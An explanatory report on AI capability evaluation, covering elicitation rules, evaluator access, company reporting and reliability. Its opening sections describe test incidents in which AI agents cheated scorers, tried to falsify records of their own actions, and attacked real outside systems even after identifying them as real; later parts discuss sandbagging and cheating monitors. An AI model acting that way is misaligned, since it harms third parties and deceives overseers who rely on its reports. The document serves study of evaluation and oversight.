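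Most of the agents that joined the attack did so to learn how the test was scored. They had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they thought the scorer would check their methods. It didn't, so they could have passed without attacking anyone. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small trials of this. A mistaken belief is therefore a much weaker defence for these agents than for Claude, which didn't try to conceal what it was doing. A few agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was unethical, so the test didn't make joining inevitable.

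OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the same model runs with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. This doesn't show that the model is safe, with or without those protections. If the rate fell from 50% to 0.5%, a test with 10,000 agents would still produce about 50 attempts.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't do reruns like Anthropic's, because OpenAI had shut down the research model behind most of the attack. According to The Decoder, METR had urged companies to investigate how training and working conditions produce the "motives" behind such behaviour, but the terms agreed with OpenAI excluded training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the records in time, although that model had supplied about 5% of the agents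 involved. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but weaker evidence of what caused it.

### Meta's explanation

Meta gave a much shorter explanation for its incident. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes its statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". The statement explains how the model got online but not why it attacked a real company. Meta said it was investigating.

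In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected misconfigurations as an excuse and called for federal standards for testing and containment. This position holds companies responsible for their contractors' mistakes but does not settle how the models should have behaved.

### Why one cause does not rule out the other

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos mainly blames the test. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar had already called OpenAI's incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's. The models can reasonably be defended along these lines. They were instructed to attack and told in the prompt that everything was simulated, and a model that gave up whenever a practice network looked realistic would be useless for this kind of test.

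The opposing view is that an instruction to attack a practice target doesn't cover strangers' systems, so a model that detects signs of a real system should stop, or at least check. Even in July, Anthropic said something similar: a human participant would probably have realised what was happening from the lengths Mythos 5 had to go to. Blaming the prompt works best for the first steps that Mythos 5 and the internal research model took outside the exercise, when they had little evidence that the prompt was wrong. It doesn't work for Opus 4.7 or most of OpenAI's agents, which had identified their targets as real.

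Even where the defence is strong, it doesn't make the test the only cause. Claude's break-ins required both an open connection and a model willing to use it against outsiders. Closing the connection would have prevented all of them, and so would a model that stopped in time. It therefore makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. The expected number of harmful runs is:

number of tests × chance of an accidental connection × chance that a connected model does harm

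Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests and 1% of them have an accidental connection. If the rates from Anthropic's simulated exercise applied, Mythos 5 would do harm in 82 tests and Mythos 5.1 in 33. Reducing accidental connections to 0.1% of tests would lower these numbers to about 8 and 3.

METR's 2024 method doesn't count failures caused by a broken test against the model, because its purpose is to measure what the model could do in a working one. The same reasoning doesn't apply to judging how a model behaves, because workplaces also have wrong instructions and connections that someone forgot to close, and people need to know what a model will do when it encounters them.

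A better test can also improve the model's behavior. Anthropic reran the internal research model and told it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every rerun that started from the point when its target went down, the model stopped within four turns.

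## What evaluation protocols now require

Testers once had to decide for themselves how hard to work before counting a failure against a model, but several public bodies have now written rules or advice on this. AISI has a checklist for its own elicitation research. In July 2026 nine countries and the European Union published advice for independent evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and describes it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The elicitation rules in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

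| Document | Who elicits | How hard | Assumed user | What they report | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI checklist | AISI's researchers | Until they run out of promising techniques | Attackers with varying skill, knowledge and computing | Positive and negative results, within AISI | No, internal practice |
| International Network | Independent evaluators | As hard as the purpose of the test requires | Depends on the purpose | Each change to the set-up, the reason and the effect | No |
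| NIST draft | Developers, buyers and independent evaluators | Depends on the objective | Depends on the objective | Details of the test, data and qualified claims | No |
| EU Code | Developers of the most advanced models, and outside evaluators | At least the state of the art | Likely attackers and expected customers | Methods, results and sample runs, to the EU's AI Office | On companies that sign |

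The EU Code has the most force. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand access to a model or recall it. The chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", and the experts who led the drafting assumed this meant 5 to 15 companies.

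Developers that sign the Code commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", which should minimise the risks of weak testing and of sandbagging. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about and the tools and scaffolds that customers are expected to use. The Code doesn't set a number of hours or tokens.

These standards can give very different scores. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model OpenAI built for its coding product Codex. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold, but less than an hour in Codex. METR used somewhat different tasks for the two estimates, and suspects that Codex suits a different way of working. Someone worried about misuse needs the higher figure, while a customer who plans to leave Codex running unattended would learn more from the lower one.

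The other documents require less. AISI's checklist includes "detecting and fixing egregious failures". The International Network tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on "data that is distinct from the set used to report final results". The Network's advice is mainly for automatically scored question-and-answer tests, and leaves most agent-specific problems, and the interpretation of results, to other documents. Under NIST's draft, evaluators should define their objective first because "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", as quoted by Princeton University researchers in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

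### The mistakes these rules are meant to prevent

AISI's researchers begin with a baseline, the score a model gets in a simple set-up. Without one, a team that scores 60% with an elaborate scaffold can't tell whether the scaffold helped, since a plain prompt might have scored 58%. They also run a small pilot before the full experiment, which would catch a fault like the one in Jo's first scoring program, which gave every prompt 0%.

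The International Network adds that an evaluation can fail because the company running the model for the testers is using a degraded copy, such as one that stores its parameters less precisely to save memory or has a shorter context window. The fault then lies in neither the prompt nor the developer's original model. Average scores may not reveal the problem, so the network advises evaluators to compare a few early results with the developer's published ones and investigate any large difference. A difference could also mean that the developer worked harder on elicitation, which would be useful to know too.

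Keeping practice tasks separate from held-out tasks prevents testers from mistaking luck for a better prompt. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 25 tasks, and each prompt has a 50% chance of success on every task. If the results are independent, the best prompt will typically score about 68% on those tasks but about 50% on new ones. The network calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploring, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

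On small benchmarks, this can leave too few tasks for a precise final score. With 100 tasks, an evaluator might have only 25 left, and a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks matters more.

Reading the transcripts of runs, as METR did with GPT-4o, can reveal formatting errors, misread instructions and subtle refusals, but it takes a lot of time. AISI collected 6,390 runs by nine models on hacking tasks for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, and many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. If half of them were that long, reading that half at 250 words a minute would take over 2,000 hours. The network therefore lets evaluators use a language model to search the transcripts, provided they check a sample of its judgements against those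 of people.

Pre-registration, or writing down the plan before running the test, makes selective reporting harder. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a procedure in which evaluators set their goals, design the test, register the plan and then document every departure from it. The researchers borrow the idea from medicine, where drug companies had hidden evidence that their products didn't work or had side effects. AI developers have a similar incentive. A company could run ten benchmarks and publish only the six that make its model look good, or try five scaffolds in a test of dangerous abilities and report only the one that scored lowest.

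Elicitation is hard to plan because nobody knows at the start which prompt will work best, but evaluators can register their budget, their held-out tasks and the point at which they will stop looking for improvements. Starace had registered the comparison of scaffolds, so readers can see where the comparison departed from the plan and judge the results accordingly. But a pre-registered plan can still be weak. A team could register one attempt with a bare prompt, follow the plan exactly and still miss a dangerous ability.

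Safety margins allow for abilities the testers missed. Companies that sign the EU Code define levels of risk in terms of a model's abilities, and must leave a margin when they decide whether a model has reached a level. Suppose a company's limit is solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 42%. If later work on its earlier models usually added 10 points, the company's best estimate for the new model is 52%, which is over the limit. The Code lists under-elicitation and the accuracy of past assessments among the things to consider, but lets each company choose the size of its margin. Even a generous margin wouldn't have covered Project Naptime's gain with GPT-4 Turbo.

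### What testers can see and change

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators often get too little access to avoid false negatives, where they miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they overestimate one. The paper proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | When it might be suitable |
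|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Models with significantly better abilities |
| AL3, white-box | Also see all internal values and fine-tune the model | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

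Evaluators also get more information about the model at each level. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards they find in the EU Code: best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

Even at the lowest level, a model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal from a lack of ability. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, removes most of the problem. When successes are rare, an evaluator who can see the probability of the right answer doesn't have to wait for the model to produce it by chance. Fine-tuning helps most, and a single example was often enough to unlock the password-locked models.

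More time reduces both kinds of mistake, because evaluators can fix their tests and rerun any that give surprising results. The EU Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers have reasons to limit access. An outsider who can fine-tune a model may learn how to get round its safeguards, and one who sees its probabilities may work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements and restricted accounts. That seems plausible for a handful of trusted evaluators, but some of the hoped-for technical tools, such as secure computing that hides the model from the evaluator, are still too slow or awkward for large tests.

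### One refusal under two sets of rules

Suppose a tester asks a model to find the security flaw in a program. The model identifies the right line in its written reasoning but declines to answer because the request looks like hacking, so the scoring program records a failure.

If a model refused a task, a company testing it for danger under the EU Code would blame the test. The Code requires enough engineering support to find and fix "software bugs or model refusals" that make a model look less capable than it is. The company would repeat the task with a helpful-only version of the model, since an attacker might get around the refusal. If it couldn't repeat the task, its safety margin would have to allow for the missing result.

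An independent evaluator following the International Network's advice would first ask what the test was for. If a software firm wanted to know whether the model could check its programmers' code, the evaluator would leave the model's safeguards on, as they would be when the firm used it, record that choice, and count any refusal against the product.

Suppose the model solves 60 of 100 such tasks, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. If the helpful-only version solves the refused tasks at the same rate as the model solved the others, it will get 15 of them right. The company should report 75% as its estimate of what an attacker could achieve, while the evaluator should tell the firm to expect 60%.

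The evaluator's decision is harder if the refusals stop when the prompt states that the programmer owns the code. Adding that sentence seems fair, since every programmer at the firm could do the same. But the evaluator found the problem by reading held-out runs, and the network wants evaluators to improve prompts only on other tasks. It also tells them to read failed runs for problems and consider rerunning part of the test. It gives no rule for distinguishing a fault in the test from a prompt that could have been better, though METR at least attempted one in its 2024 guidelines. The safest course is to add the sentence and run the test on new tasks.

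### What companies report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' published testing with the EU Code's requirements. Three of the companies described their elicitation.

| Company and model | Extra attempts or computing | Tools and scaffolds | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hacking, weapons and alignment tests | Hacking and weapons tests | Weapons tests |
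| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Hacking and AI self-improvement tests | Tools in hacking tests, scaffolds in unspecified tests | Unspecified tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hacking, AI research and deception tests | Hacking, AI research and deception tests | None listed |

The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models it examined from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies may have done some without reporting it, but outsiders can't judge how much the models' low scores mean.

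Results are hard to compare even among the three companies that described their methods. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at some hacking tasks, while Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 72% in 12 attempts and more than 99% in 50. Readers therefore need to see the number of attempts next to each score. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports also left out the level and type of access evaluators had to the model.

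In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for underestimating their models through weak elicitation and not sharing enough for outsiders to tell by how much. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated that a model was safe.

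Better elicitation would address only the first complaint. Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its example of weak elicitation. Anthropic claimed to have shown that the model couldn't do software tasks that take people two to eight hours, but on at least one test it seems to have got much less out of the model than it could have. The example for the second complaint is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reported four biology tests. O3 did so well on one that the test was nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, and didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion. Better elicitation wouldn't have fixed that, because the scores were already high.

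The companies can reasonably argue that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in practice. METR makes a similar point about software agents, noting that earlier ones solved hard coding tasks that take people an hour, yet made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Likewise, a model could beat experts on written biology questions and be little help to a novice in a laboratory. But a company that relies on this argument should make it openly and provide evidence, for example from a trial with novices. Otherwise it can dismiss a high score as unrealistic while still treating a low one as proof of safety.

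The EU Code partly answers Stein-Perlman. Companies that sign must explain in detail why they consider a model's risks acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold. They must also describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and provide at least five random samples from each relevant test. But they send this to the AI Office and don't have to publish the full report, so outside critics may be no better informed.

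### OpenAI's assurances to METR

Outside evaluators can ask the developer about techniques they wouldn't know to look for. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it sent OpenAI a list of questions and based its conclusions partly on the answers. OpenAI said that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. For its assessment, METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

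This kind of assurance makes it clearer who is responsible. If OpenAI turned out to have withheld a much better scaffold, the fault would lie with OpenAI's statement, not METR's effort. But OpenAI could vouch only for what it knew, so its statement doesn't cover techniques invented after release.

In its own checks, METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It gave the model two projects that would each take a person more than 20 hours, and the model failed all five attempts at both, as GPT-5 had. METR then looked for scoring mistakes that could have made the time horizon too low.

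| Scoring | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result, with cheating counted as failure | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| With cheating counted as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs. It calls this procedure highly biased, because looking for faults only in failures will almost always raise the score. To balance this, METR also looked for unearned passes. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and people confirmed 14 of them.

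The two changes together nearly double the estimate, but they don't change METR's conclusion that the kinds of catastrophe it studied were unlikely if progress continued on trend. METR had projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 hours by April 2026, and considered anything below 20 hours too low for those risks. That wide margin did more to protect the conclusion than precise decisions about which failures were spurious. The projection seems to have held up, since METR measured 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, counting its cheating as failure.

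The arrangement wasn't fully independent. METR had about two weeks, and on 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test, so METR had to collect its main results again. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review covered confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

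### Who checks for overestimated reliability

Most of these rules are meant to stop testers from underestimating a dangerous model. AISI's checklist is explicitly about the upper limit of a model's abilities. The EU Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of systemic risk and requires tests that match how customers will use the model. But a company can meet those requirements without estimating how often its chatbot gives an ordinary user a good answer.

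The International Network discusses reliability in a little more detail. It says evaluators measuring typical performance must make sure their results reflect how the model would perform in practice. It suggests using average accuracy for typical use and worst-case figures for judging risk, and warns that elicitation can also make a model look too good if testers fit their prompts to the test. It leaves the reliability of agents to other publications, including one by the Princeton group.

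NIST's draft focuses on capability too, though it says that many of its practices also apply to robustness. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make reliability a standard objective. They had run 14 models more than 500 times on benchmarks and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability combined how consistently an agent behaves, how well it handles changes such as reworded instructions, and how well it predicts its own failures.

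They want testers to run every task several times, and they use five runs. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70% of tasks and never the rest, while another has a 70% chance on every task. Both score 70% on average. Over five runs, the first gets 70% of the tasks right every time and the second only 17%. A company could use the first agent safely by keeping it away from the tasks it can't do, but the second could fail on any task.

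The researchers also want reports to state whether a person will check the agent's work. Accuracy of 90% may be fine for an assistant whose user reviews everything. At the same accuracy, an agent handling ten requests a day on its own would have only a 35% chance of getting through a day without a mistake.
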